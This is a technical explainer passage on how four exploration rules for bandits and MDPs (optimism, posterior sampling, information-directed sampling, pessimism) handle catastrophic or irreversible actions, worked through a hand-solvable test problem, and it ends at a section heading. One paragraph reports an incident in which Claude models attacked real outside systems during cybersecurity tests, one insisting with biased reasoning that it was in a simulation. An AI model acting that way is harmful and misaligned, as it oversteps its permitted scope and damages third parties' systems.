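# Optimism, posterior sampling, information-directed sampling and pessimism: which rules for acting under uncertainty take catastrophic actions

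## Acting under uncertainty when some actions cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents, such as robots or software, that learn what to do by acting. An agent repeatedly takes an action, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward. It does not know beforehand how its world responds to its actions, and it often has to choose an action while several descriptions of that world fit the evidence. Optimism, posterior sampling, information-directed sampling and pessimism are four general rules for making that choice. They differ most when the same action would be excellent under one description and catastrophic under another.

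### Bandits, decision processes and hypotheses

In the simplest setting, the multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions ("arms", after the levers of slot machines) whose average payoffs it does not know. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that has pulled two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with 2 successes. If the agent always pulls the arm with the best record, it will almost certainly keep pulling the first arm forever. But five pulls are too few to rule out that the third arm is the best, so an agent with many rounds left should try it more. Exploring does little harm here because a wasted pull loses at most one success and does not affect later rounds.

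A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states to the bandit problem. The agent's action in its current state determines, usually with some randomness, both the reward and the next state. A policy assigns an action to each state. A bad action in an MDP can put the agent in a worse state, possibly one it can never leave, whereas in a bandit the agent faces the same choice again.

A hypothesis is a complete candidate description of how the world responds to actions. It specifies a payoff distribution for every arm of a bandit, or all the rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule as data come in, which gives the posterior. Other agents keep a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, without assigning them probabilities. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical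 Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) describes the usual method for MDPs, which is to draw a region around the estimated rewards and transitions wide enough to contain the true MDP with high probability. Both kinds of agent have a plausible set, made up of the hypotheses that lie inside a confidence bound or have a posterior above some minimum.

The standard measure of how well an agent learns is regret, the reward it loses compared with always acting on the true hypothesis. For a bandit over $T$ rounds,

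$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})\right],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the mean payoff of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm the agent pulls in round $t$. Regret depends on which hypothesis is true, so theorists either average it over the prior (Bayesian regret) or take the hypothesis on which it is largest (worst-case regret). Most of the theory looks for rules whose regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

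All of this describes online learning, in which the agent gathers its data by acting. If it overrates an arm, it will pull that arm and correct its estimate, losing reward in the process. In offline learning, the agent must choose a policy using only a fixed dataset collected by some other policy. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent cannot test its predictions about actions missing from the dataset. If it overrates one of those actions, the mistake goes uncorrected until the policy is in use.

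The four rules, in a line each:

- Optimism: choose the action with the highest value under any hypothesis in the plausible set. The usual form is the upper confidence bound, or UCB.
- Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling: draw one hypothesis at random from the posterior and do what is best under it.
- Information-directed sampling (IDS): choose the mix of actions with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained about which action is best.
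- Pessimism: choose the action or policy whose value under its worst plausible hypothesis is highest. It is mainly a rule for offline learning.

### Dangerous hypotheses and three kinds of bad outcome

We call a hypothesis dangerous if the best action under it would be catastrophic under another plausible hypothesis. The danger comes from acting on the hypothesis, not from the world it describes, which is usually a pleasant one where the bold action succeeds.

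In September 2026, Anthropic analysed incidents with this structure, in which several of its Claude models attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Attacking was part of the exercise if the systems were simulated, but a break-in if they were real. One model kept stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and Anthropic judged that reasoning to be biased. A cautious decision rule would have been of limited help to an agent that had already dismissed the possibility that the systems were real, because all four rules take the posterior or the plausible set as given.

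"Catastrophic" can mean at least three things. One is a large loss in a single round, after which the agent has the same options as before. Whether later rounds can make up for it depends on the size of the loss and the number of rounds left. Bandit theory normally assumes that rewards, or at least average rewards, are bounded, which limits the loss from any one mistake. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) keeps an upper bound of 1 on an action's reward but removes the lower bound, on the grounds that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings arbitrarily large benefit.

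A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the lost reward, or an action that leads to such a state. The loss in each round may be modest, but it adds up because it never ends. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. The paper also notes that MDP theory usually rules out traps, either by resetting the agent to a starting state at regular intervals or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. Without some such assumption, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

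The remaining kind is a breached safety constraint. The designer sets a limit on some cost, in expectation or at every step, and keeps that cost separate from reward, so an agent can collect excellent reward while breaching the constraint. No amount of reward can offset the breach. A large loss or a trap, by contrast, enters the same sum as the gains, so it can be outweighed if the gains are big enough or the harm is unlikely enough.

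### A test problem

This problem can be solved by hand. In each of $T$ rounds, an agent chooses between two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. "Try" gives +1 if it is harmless and −100 if it is harmful, and a single try reveals which. The agent's posterior probability for harmless is 5%, and a hypothesis counts as plausible if its posterior is at least 1%, so both hypotheses are plausible. "Harmless" is the dangerous one because the best action under it is to try, which gives −100 if "harmful" is true.

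We call this the test problem. It is similar to Liaw and Plaut's model but simpler. In their model, the agent either abstains, which gives a reward of 0 and no information, or commits to an action of uncertain value. Their agent also sees a fresh input each round and can judge how unfamiliar it is, whereas the agent in the test problem has no such information.

The problem comes in two versions. In the recoverable version a harmful try costs 100 once, after which the agent can stay for the remaining rounds. In the trap version it costs 100 in that round and in every round afterwards, whatever the agent does. The total rewards are:

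| What is true | Stay throughout | Try in round 1, then do the best thing left |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (5%) | 0 | $T$ |
| Harmful, recoverable version (95%) | 0 | −100 |
| Harmful, trap version (95%) | 0 | −100$T$ |

The benchmark for any rule is the Bayes-optimal choice, which maximises expected total reward under the posterior and counts the future value of what the agent will learn. In the recoverable version, trying in the first round has an expected total of

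$$0.05 \times T - 0.95 \times 100 = 0.05\,T - 95.$$

This is positive only when $T$ exceeds 1,900. Waiting never helps, because the agent learns nothing by staying and uses up rounds in which it would have earned reward if trying is harmless. So the Bayes-optimal agent tries at once if it has more than 1,900 rounds left and otherwise never tries. A single try has an expected value of −94.95, so trying is worthwhile only because of what the agent can do afterwards if the result is good.

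In the trap version the expected total is $0.05\,T - 95\,T = -94.95\,T$, which is negative at every horizon. A longer run helped in the recoverable version because a good discovery brings reward for the rest of the run, while a bad one loses 100 only once. In the trap version the loss also continues for the rest of the run, so the sign of the expected total doesn't depend on the run's length.

The same point applies to how sure the agent must be before trying the action. In the recoverable version, trying it is worthwhile when the posterior probability $p$ that it is harmless exceeds $100/(T+100)$, where $T$ is the number of rounds left. This threshold is about 99% with one round left, 50% with 100 and 5% with 1,900. In the trap version, the threshold is about 99% however many rounds are left.

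The Bayes-optimal agent is not especially safe. With 10,000 rounds ahead, it tries the risky action in the recoverable version for an expected gain of 405, although it is 95% sure of losing 100. That is sensible if a loss of 100 accurately reflects how bad the harm is. If no gain could justify the harm, a constraint is the better way to represent it. Requiring the chance of harm to stay below 10%, for instance, rules out the action in both versions at any horizon.

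Worst-case regret ranks the options differently again. In the recoverable version, trying has a regret of at most 100 (if the action is harmful), and staying throughout has a regret of up to $T$ (if it is harmless). Of these two plans, trying has the lower worst-case regret once $T$ exceeds 100, rather than 1,900, because worst-case regret does not depend on the 95% probability.

### Why agents seldom compute the benchmark

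The test problem is easy because one arm is fully known and a single pull settles the value of the other. Part of that convenience generalises. As Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, recounts, Bradt and colleagues showed in 1956 that with one known arm the Bayes-optimal strategy is a stopping rule. The agent computes an index for the unknown arm from its posterior and the number of rounds left, pulls that arm while the index is above the known payoff, and then switches for good. One can read the index as the highest price per round worth paying for access to the arm. In the recoverable test problem with $m$ rounds left it works out, before any try, at

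$$\frac{0.05\,m - 95}{0.05\,m + 0.95}.$$

The expected payoff per round from trying passes zero at 1,900 rounds and reaches about 0.81 at 10,000. An agent with 10,000 rounds ahead should therefore prefer trying to a guaranteed 0.8 a round.

When both arms are unknown, finding the Bayesian strategy "appears to be a hopeless optimisation problem", in Lattimore's words. The agent has to plan over its own future states of knowledge. Murphy considers $n$ arms that each pay 0 or 1. The agent's state of knowledge is a count of wins and losses for every arm, so there are on the order of $h^{2n}$ possible states over $h$ rounds. For two arms and 100 rounds the exact count is about 4.6 million, which a laptop can handle. For ten arms and 1,000 rounds it is about $5 \times 10^{41}$. Gittins proved a famous exception in 1979. If the run is infinite and the agent discounts future reward at a constant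 rate, it can compute an index for each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest index. The result does not carry over to finite runs without discounting.

MDPs are harder because the agent must plan over pairs of a physical state and a belief state. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) calls the exact solution intractable "even for tiny state spaces". Beliefs are either continuous or discrete and potentially unlimited in number, and to predict the next step the agent must average over the entire posterior, which has a closed form only for some simple models. *EUBRL* (2025) also calls the exact solution intractable and draws the usual conclusion that agents generally have to approximate it.

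The test problem gives the agent the 5% figure, which it would otherwise have to work out from evidence. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies a single decision in which the agent knows how the evidence arises, as a program that turns the hidden truth and some random numbers into a report, but has to compute the probabilities itself. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method makes the Bayes-optimal choice for every such program unless one action is best whatever the truth is. The test problem has no such action. The difficulty persists with only two possible reports, because the posterior can lie so close to the break-even point that a tiny difference in likelihood changes the right answer. Liu's theorem concerns the worst case, and plenty of real evidence is easier to interpret. Estimating the posterior by simulation works when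 the number of possible reports is limited and the agent can accept a choice that is approximately right on average.

The four rules choose actions without solving the planning problem. Optimism requires only the most favourable member of the plausible set, pessimism only the least favourable, and posterior sampling one random draw. IDS requires more, a comparison of expected loss and information, but only for the coming round. None of the rules involves comparing $0.05\,T$ with 95, the calculation that settled the test problem, so their answers to it differ. Under optimism the agent tries at once in both versions. Under posterior sampling it tries with probability 5% in each round until it has tried, and under IDS it tries with a much smaller probability. Under pessimism it stays.

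## Optimism: acting on the best plausible hypothesis

Optimism, the rule that makes an agent try at once in the test problem, has some of the strongest guarantees in reinforcement learning, but those guarantees rest on assumptions that don't hold in the trap version of the problem.

### The UCB index

In a bandit, an optimistic agent gives each arm an index, roughly the highest average payoff that the data still allow, and pulls the arm with the highest index. The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed for rewards between 0 and 1. After $n$ pulls in total, $n_j$ of them on arm $j$, the index of that arm is

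$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the arm's average reward so far. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent pulls others, so UCB1 never gives up on an arm for good.

The three arms from the previous section had 600 successes in 1,000 pulls, 400 in 1,000 and 2 in 5. Their indices are 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so the agent pulls the third arm. An index of 2.14 is higher than any average could be, but only the ranking matters. If the third arm keeps succeeding 40% of the time, its index falls below the first arm's after about 140 more pulls.

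UCB1 pulls an inferior arm only if the best arm's average is misleadingly low, the inferior arm's average is misleadingly high, or the inferior arm's bonus is still more than half the gap $\Delta_j$ between the two true means. Misleading averages are rare, and the bonus becomes small enough after $8 \ln n / \Delta_j^2$ pulls. Auer and colleagues conclude that the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm is at most

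$$\frac{8 \ln n}{\Delta_j^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Expected regret therefore grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, but regret in an unlucky run can be much higher.

### Choosing a policy and a model together

In an MDP the plausible set contains complete models, and the agent needs a policy for the whole of one. The UCRL2 algorithm, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, searches over policies and models at once. At the start of episode $k$ it picks, up to a small numerical tolerance,

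$$(\tilde{\pi}_k, \tilde{M}_k) \in \arg\max_{\pi,\; M \in \mathcal{M}_k} \rho(M, \pi),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_k$ is the plausible set and $\rho(M, \pi)$ is the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ in model $M$. Suppose the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N$ times by round $t$. A model belongs to the plausible set if, for every such pair, its mean reward lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{7 \log(2SAt/\delta)}{2\max(1, N)}}$$

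of the observed average and its transition probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S \log(2At/\delta)}{\max(1, N)}}$$

in total. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. The agent follows the chosen policy until it has doubled its count for some pair, then recomputes everything.

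The search is simple. For each action, the agent assumes the highest reward inside the bound, then moves as much probability as the bound permits to the most valuable next state, taking it from the least valuable states first. So if the data leave any doubt about how often an action ends in disaster, the optimistic model reduces the probability of disaster first.

R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is an older and cruder algorithm that labels every state-action pair as known or unknown. In its model, an unknown pair gives the maximum possible reward and leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. Once the agent has visited a pair often enough, it replaces these assumptions with the observed reward and transition frequencies.

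### Either right or better informed

Researchers had used optimism for years as a handy trick before they had a theory of it. The justification that Brafman and Tennenholtz give is that the optimistic policy "is always either optimal or it leads to efficient learning". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The plausible set contains the true hypothesis, at least with high probability.
2. The value of the optimistic policy under the optimistic hypothesis is therefore at least as high as the best value achievable in the real world.
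3. If the agent really earns about that much, it is doing as well as it could.
4. If it earns less, the optimistic hypothesis is wrong about something the agent ran into, and the agent now has data on it.
5. There are only so many things to be wrong about, so the shortfalls eventually die out.

Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, set out the algebra that most proofs share. Write $V^*$ for the best achievable value, $\tilde{V}$ for the optimistic value and $V$ for what the agent's policy is really worth. Then

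$$V^* - V = (V^* - \tilde{V}) + (\tilde{V} - V).$$

The first bracket is zero or negative by step 2, so regret is at most the second bracket, the amount by which the agent overrates its own policy. This amount shrinks with data. The corresponding lemma for R-max says that over any stretch of $T$ steps, either the agent's average reward is within $\alpha$ of optimal, or the agent has at least an $\alpha/R_{\max}$ chance of playing an unknown pair. Here $T$ is long enough for a good policy's average reward to get close to its long-run value.

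Steps 4 and 5 assume that the agent survives its mistake. Learning that an action is catastrophic is useful only if the agent can then do something else. In the trap version of the test problem, the first four steps still hold. The agent tries the action, loses 100 and learns for certain that the action is harmful. But it then loses 100 in every remaining round and has no more decisions in which to use that knowledge.

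Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state in which every action but one leads somewhere very bad. They argue that a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action, so it can learn what to do there only if it can return many times. They therefore define a policy's value as its value from the worst starting state. By that benchmark, an agent stuck in a trap is doing as well as possible, because the trap is the worst starting state. They consider their results interesting mainly for problems in which every state can be reached from every other.

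Jaksch and colleagues assume instead that the MDP has a finite diameter $D$. This is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest policy, for the hardest pair of states. An agent that wanders into a bad region can then get out in about $D$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34\,D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

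They also prove that for every algorithm there is some MDP on which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, so a large diameter raises every learner's worst-case regret. In the trap version, if the action is harmful, the diameter is infinite and the upper bound guarantees nothing. Adding a separate limit on costs does not remove the assumption that the agent can recover from any mistake. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) still need it in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, and they expect the agent to breach its limit early on, while its model is poor.

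The guarantee also becomes weaker as the worst possible loss grows, but the agent does not become more careful. The theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, and for any other range Jaksch and colleagues multiply the bound by the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. That factor is 101 in the test problem, and it would be 1,000,001 if a harmful try had a reward of −1,000,000.

### What enters the choice in the test problem

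An optimistic agent considers only the largest possible total for trying, $T$, and tries because $T$ exceeds the 0 from staying. It would still try if the loss were a million instead of 100, even with one round left, because the rule ignores the loss. With a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of a one-off loss of a million, the Bayes-optimal agent would try only if more than 19 million rounds remained.

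The 95% doesn't affect the optimistic agent's choice either, once "harmless" is in the plausible set. The agent does the same thing whether "harmless" has a probability of 5% or 50%.

UCB1 behaves much the same way, and it also repeats the mistake. Suppose every try is harmful, the loss is recoverable, and the agent does not know that one try is enough to find this out. Rewards now run from −100 to 1, so the designer rescales them to fit the formula. In 10,000 rounds, the agent tries the action 18 times. If each harmful try instead loses a million, the agent tries it 17 times. Rescaling makes the bonus grow in proportion to the loss, so the agent gathers about the same amount of information while losing ten thousand times as much per try.

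Raising the plausibility threshold from 1% to 10% removes "harmless" from the set, so the agent stays in every round and never finds out whether that hypothesis is true. In the recoverable version, a 1% threshold happens to match the Bayes-optimal choice when 9,900 rounds remain, or 99 million rounds if the loss is a million. In the trap version, the threshold would have to be about 99%, and a set that strict never holds more than one hypothesis, so the agent has no hypotheses to choose between. A designer who knows the stakes and the horizon can pick a threshold that gives sensible behaviour, but the designer has then weighed the loss against the gain on the agent's behalf.

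Data gathered beforehand can also change the answer. The odds on "harmless" start at 1 to 19, and evidence a little over five times as likely under "harmful" would lower them below 1 to 99 and remove "harmless" from the set. Records of other agents' tries or a good simulation might provide that evidence. It has to arrive before the first round, because staying reveals nothing and the optimistic agent does not wait.

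Algorithms that use only confidence bounds are worse off here because they have no counterpart to the 95%. For an action the agent has never taken, the UCRL2 reward bound extends more than 2 on either side of the estimate. Rewards only run from 0 to 1, so every reward is plausible, whatever the value of $\delta$. Narrowing the bound requires data on the action, and an agent without prior data gets it by taking the action.

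Optimism also ignores ways of finding out that lose less reward. Suppose we add an action "inspect" to the test problem, which lowers reward by 1 and reveals whether trying is harmless. In both versions, a Bayes-optimal agent with more than 21 rounds ahead would inspect first, because the expected gain, $0.05\,(T-1) - 1$, is then positive and higher than that of trying without inspecting. The optimistic agent never inspects, so it can learn that trying is harmful only by suffering the harm. Under the hypothesis it acts on, trying is harmless, and inspecting would only waste a round and a point of reward.

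### How separate bounds compound

In the test problem, the optimistic agent acts on a hypothesis with a 5% posterior probability. In larger problems, it can act on hypotheses far less probable than any the designer meant to allow. For example, UCRL2 sets its bounds separately for each state and action, and its optimistic model takes the favourable end of all of them at once.

Suppose trying is harmless only if ten independent conditions hold, each with a probability of 50%. The chance that all ten hold is about 0.1%. An agent that applies the 1% threshold to complete hypotheses rules out the hypothesis that all ten hold, so it stays. If it applies the threshold to each condition separately, all ten pass, so it tries. In the recoverable version, trying at those odds makes sense only if more than 102,300 rounds remain.

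Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the effect in two small examples that can be solved exactly. In one, the agent chooses between a high road that pays 1 for certain and a low road with $\tau$ uncertain steps. The agent's beliefs about the mean rewards of those steps are independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation $\epsilon/\sqrt{\tau}$. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the low road's total value is $\epsilon$ however many steps there are. An agent that adds $c$ standard deviations of optimism should take the low road only if $c\epsilon > 1$. The usual algorithms add a bonus at every step instead, which comes to

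$$\tau \times \frac{c\epsilon}{\sqrt{\tau}} = c\epsilon\sqrt{\tau}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $c = 2$, the right bonus is 0.2 and the agent should take the high road. Dividing the low road into 100 steps raises the bonus to 2, so the agent takes the low road, even though the probability that it is better is about $10^{-23}$. In the optimistic model, every step is two standard deviations above its mean. Each step has a 2.3% chance of being at least that good, and the chance that all 100 are is about $10^{-164}$.

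The other example spreads the uncertainty over states instead of time. An action leads to one of $N$ equally likely states, whose values are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation $\epsilon\sqrt{N}$. The action's value is the average over those states, so its standard deviation is $\epsilon$. The usual algorithms average the bonuses instead of the variances, which gives a bonus of $c\epsilon\sqrt{N}$. Lowering $c$ does not fix this, because a value that suits a hundred steps or states leaves the agent not optimistic enough when there are only a few.

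Osband and Van Roy also describe this geometrically. Separate bounds on $S$ quantities form a box, while the combinations that the data support fill an ellipse inside it. An optimistic algorithm picks a corner of the box, which is too far out by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$. They checked this on a problem with no decisions. A starting state leads at random to one of many others that pay 0 or 1, and the true value is one half. After 1,000 episodes, a simple average of the results was close to the true value. The optimistic estimate from UCRL2 grew far too high as the number of states increased, even when they gave it the exact transition probabilities.

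The same factor appears in the regret bounds. For episodes of $H$ rounds, with logarithms left out, the bound for UCRL2 is $HS\sqrt{AT}$, while Osband and Van Roy prove $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for posterior sampling. A factor of $\sqrt{S}$ in regret means a factor of $S$ in the time needed to reach a given average loss, so a problem with 100 states would take UCRL2 100 times as long. The bounds aren't fully comparable because the one for UCRL2 holds for every MDP and the one for posterior sampling is an average over the prior. Upper bounds also can't show that an algorithm performs badly, but Osband and Van Roy's simulations support the gap. On a chain of $N$ states where only an agent that always moves right earns anything, learning time grew roughly as $N^5$ for UCRL2 and $N^3$ for posterior sampling.

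Each episode in those simulations starts afresh, so excess optimism only wastes time. When a mistake is permanent, the same calculation can lead an agent into a trap because of a practically impossible hypothesis.

### Tighter bounds

The obvious remedy is to be optimistic over the ellipse instead of the box. But in linear bandits, where payoffs depend on several shared unknowns, finding the best point of such a set can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Osband and Van Roy suspected that in MDPs, too, any optimistic algorithm that needs as little data as posterior sampling would be computationally intractable.

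For MDPs with a finite number of states, this now looks too negative. In the same year, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) showed in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that a modified form of value iteration, the standard method for solving a known MDP, has a worst-case regret of about $\sqrt{HSAT}$ in long runs. That is lower than the bound Osband and Van Roy had proved for posterior sampling. The improvement comes from putting the bonus on the estimated value of what comes next as a whole, rather than on each transition probability. However, the run must last at least $H^3S^3A$ rounds, which is two billion for 100 states, two actions and episodes of ten rounds.

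For tasks without resets, researchers have improved UCRL2 by using confidence bounds that are narrower where the observed outcomes vary little. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) lowers the regret bound to about $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. The UCRL-V algorithm, from *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, reaches $\sqrt{DSAT}$, which matches the lower bound apart from logarithms. With 100 states, a diameter of 20 and five possible successors, these regret bounds are respectively about 20 and 45 times smaller than UCRL2's, ignoring constants.

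Tighter bounds make an optimistic agent somewhat safer. They shrink the plausible set, and bounds that treat several uncertainties jointly can exclude worlds like the one in which ten coin flips all have to come up heads. But the agent still acts on the best hypothesis that remains, however bad the others are. Both improved versions of UCRL2 also keep the assumption that the agent can reach any state from any other. They would change nothing in the test problem, because the agent has no data on the outcome of trying that a sharper bound could use, and a hypothesis with a 5% posterior is not a statistical artefact.

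## Posterior sampling: acting on a hypothesis drawn at random

An optimistic agent treats a hypothesis with a 5% posterior the same as one with a 50% posterior. An agent using posterior sampling bases 5% of its choices on the first and 50% on the second.

### The algorithm

William Thompson proposed the method for bandits in 1933, and researchers largely ignored it until experiments around 2010 showed that it could beat the best existing algorithms. In each round, the agent takes three steps:

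1. Draw one hypothesis from the posterior.
2. Pull the arm with the highest average payoff under that hypothesis.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior by Bayes' rule.

The three arms have 600 successes in 1,000 pulls, 400 in 1,000 and 2 in 5. If the agent starts with a uniform prior over each arm's success rate, the third arm is the best in about 18% of draws, so the agent pulls it about 18% of the time. UCB1 would at first pull it every time.

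The 18% is also the agent's probability that the third arm really is the best. As Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, put it formally, for every action $a$ and history of data $H_t$,

$$\mathbb{P}(A_t = a \mid H_t) = \mathbb{P}(A^* = a \mid H_t),$$

where $A_t$ is the action the agent takes and $A^*$ is the best action. Given the data, the drawn hypothesis and the true one have the same distribution, so the best actions under them do too. This explains the method's other name, probability matching.

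In an MDP, the agent draws a complete model at the start of each episode, computes the best policy for it and follows that policy for the whole episode. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) names this method PSRL and proves one of the first regret bounds for a method not based on optimism. The proof splits regret in the same way as the proofs for optimism, into $(V^* - \tilde{V}) + (\tilde{V} - V)$, where $\tilde{V}$ is now the value of the policy under the drawn model. The first term is zero on average, because the drawn model and the true one have the same distribution. That again leaves only the second term, the amount by which the agent overrates its policy.

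Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2 on RiverSwim, a row of six states in which swimming left is easy and earns a little, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger reward. Over 10,000 steps, PSRL had a total regret of about 69 with regular resets and 106 without, compared with 1,260 and 3,640 for UCRL2. The swimmer can always return to an earlier state, so the comparison measures how fast the algorithms learn, not how safe they are.

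### The test problem

In the test problem, the agent draws "harmless" with probability 5% in each round, and tries the action if it does. Staying reveals nothing, so the probability remains 5% until the first try, which comes in round 20 on average. The probability that the agent has tried the action is 40.1% after 10 rounds and 99.4% after 100. The first try reveals the truth, so every later draw is correct.

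The expected totals are:

| Version and number of rounds | Stay throughout | Optimism | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable, 10 | 0 | −94.5 | −38 |
| Recoverable, 100 | 0 | −90 | −90.4 |
| Recoverable, 10,000 | 0 | 405 | 404 |
| Trap, 10 | 0 | −950 | −226 |
| Trap, 100 | 0 | −9,495 | −7,702 |
| Trap, 10,000 | 0 | −949,500 | −947,700 |

Random delay helps in short runs, because the agent may never take the gamble, but it hardly matters in long ones. In the recoverable version with 100 rounds, sampling does slightly worse than optimism, because the agent almost certainly takes the same gamble but has fewer rounds left to collect the reward if it succeeds.

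The probabilities would be the same if a harmful try caused a loss of a million, but the Bayes-optimal agent would then try only if more than 19 million rounds remained.

Posterior sampling also has no plausibility threshold. If trying is harmless only when ten coin flips all come up heads, an optimistic agent that applies the 1% threshold to complete hypotheses never tries. A sampling agent tries with probability 1/1,024 in each round, so it has a 62% chance of trying at least once in 1,000 rounds. Posterior sampling has the advantage when a hypothesis is so improbable that the agent is very unlikely to draw it in any realistic number of rounds. The optimistic agent of the previous section took a low road that had a $10^{-23}$ chance of being the better one, which a sampling agent would in practice never take.

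### Why the stakes drop out

A sampling agent considers only which action is best under each hypothesis, not how much better that action is than the alternatives.

This can protect the agent. Suppose an action normally loses 1 point, but a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million predicts that it will gain a billion. The expected gain is about 999 points, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the action at once. A sampling agent takes it with probability one in a million per round, so its chance of taking it at least once in 10,000 rounds is about 1%. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, in which anyone can sway an agent by inventing a promise large enough to outweigh its improbability.

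Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, claims some resistance to Pascal's mugging for plurality, a rule related to posterior sampling, but not for posterior sampling itself. A plurality agent takes the action that is best under the largest share of its posterior. Each hypothesis counts in proportion to its probability, however large the payoff it predicts. Posterior sampling weights hypotheses in the same way, but it sometimes takes an action that is best under only a small share of the posterior. In the test problem, a plurality agent stays in every round, while a sampling agent is nearly certain to try within 100 rounds.

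Garrabrant also derives sampling from a maximisation. The agent chooses its action probabilities so that the probability of picking the best action has the highest geometric mean across hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. With $q$ the probability of trying, the test problem becomes

$$\max_q \; 0.05 \log q + 0.95 \log(1-q),$$

and the solution is $q = 0.05$. Setting $q$ to zero would make the first term minus infinity, so the agent can never shut out a hypothesis completely. The loss of 100 does not appear in the formula.

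Garrabrant favours sampling mainly because it doesn't shut anything out. Suppose a hypothesis is right about everything except that it predicts wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. A plurality agent that gives this hypothesis enough weight never takes the action, and neither does an agent that maximises expected reward one round at a time, so neither learns that there are no wolves. A sampling agent eventually takes the action and finds out. But it would take the action just as readily if the wolves were real, because its data up to that point would be the same. The argument for sampling works in Garrabrant's setting because the agent gets good feedback in every round and being eaten counts only as a very low reward.

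The indifference to losses is worse when harm is unlikely. Suppose a sampling agent with a single round left assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that trying is harmless and earns 1, and 1% to the hypothesis that it loses a million. The agent tries with probability 99%, even though the expected value of trying is about −10,000.

Russo and Van Roy describe a way to make posterior sampling account for losses. Before sampling, the agent calculates each action's value under the worst hypothesis in a confidence set, and discards every action whose worst case is more than some margin $\alpha$ below the best worst case. It then samples as usual among the rest, so the caution comes from the pessimistic test rather than from sampling. In the test problem the worst cases are 0 for staying and −100 for a single try, so any margin below 100 leaves only staying. The agent's regret is then relative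 to the best action that passes the test, and it may settle on an action when every better one is too risky.

### Many risky options

A low probability for each risky action is little protection when there are many of them. Suppose the agent can stay or try any of 50 actions, each harmless with an independent probability of 1%. The drawn hypothesis contains at least one harmless action with probability

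$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%.$$

So in the first round the agent tries something with probability 39.5%, which is the probability that a harmless action exists, as the identity requires. But the agent does not know which action is harmless, and whichever one it tries is harmful with probability 99%. The expected reward in that round is about −39, compared with −4.75 when there was one action with a 5% chance of being harmless.

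An optimistic agent with a 1% threshold on complete hypotheses would stay. The hypothesis that one particular action is harmless and the other 49 are harmful has a probability of 0.6%, and every hypothesis with more harmless actions is even less likely. The plausible set therefore contains only the hypothesis that all 50 are harmful.

If losses are recoverable, the sampling agent keeps searching. In a run of 1,000 rounds, it makes about 39 harmful tries on average before it finds a harmless action or runs out of actions, and loses about 3,900 points. It can expect to gain less than 395 points, which is the probability that a harmless action exists times the length of the run. A Bayes-optimal agent would start searching only if more than 9,900 rounds remained.

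### Actions that are best under no hypothesis

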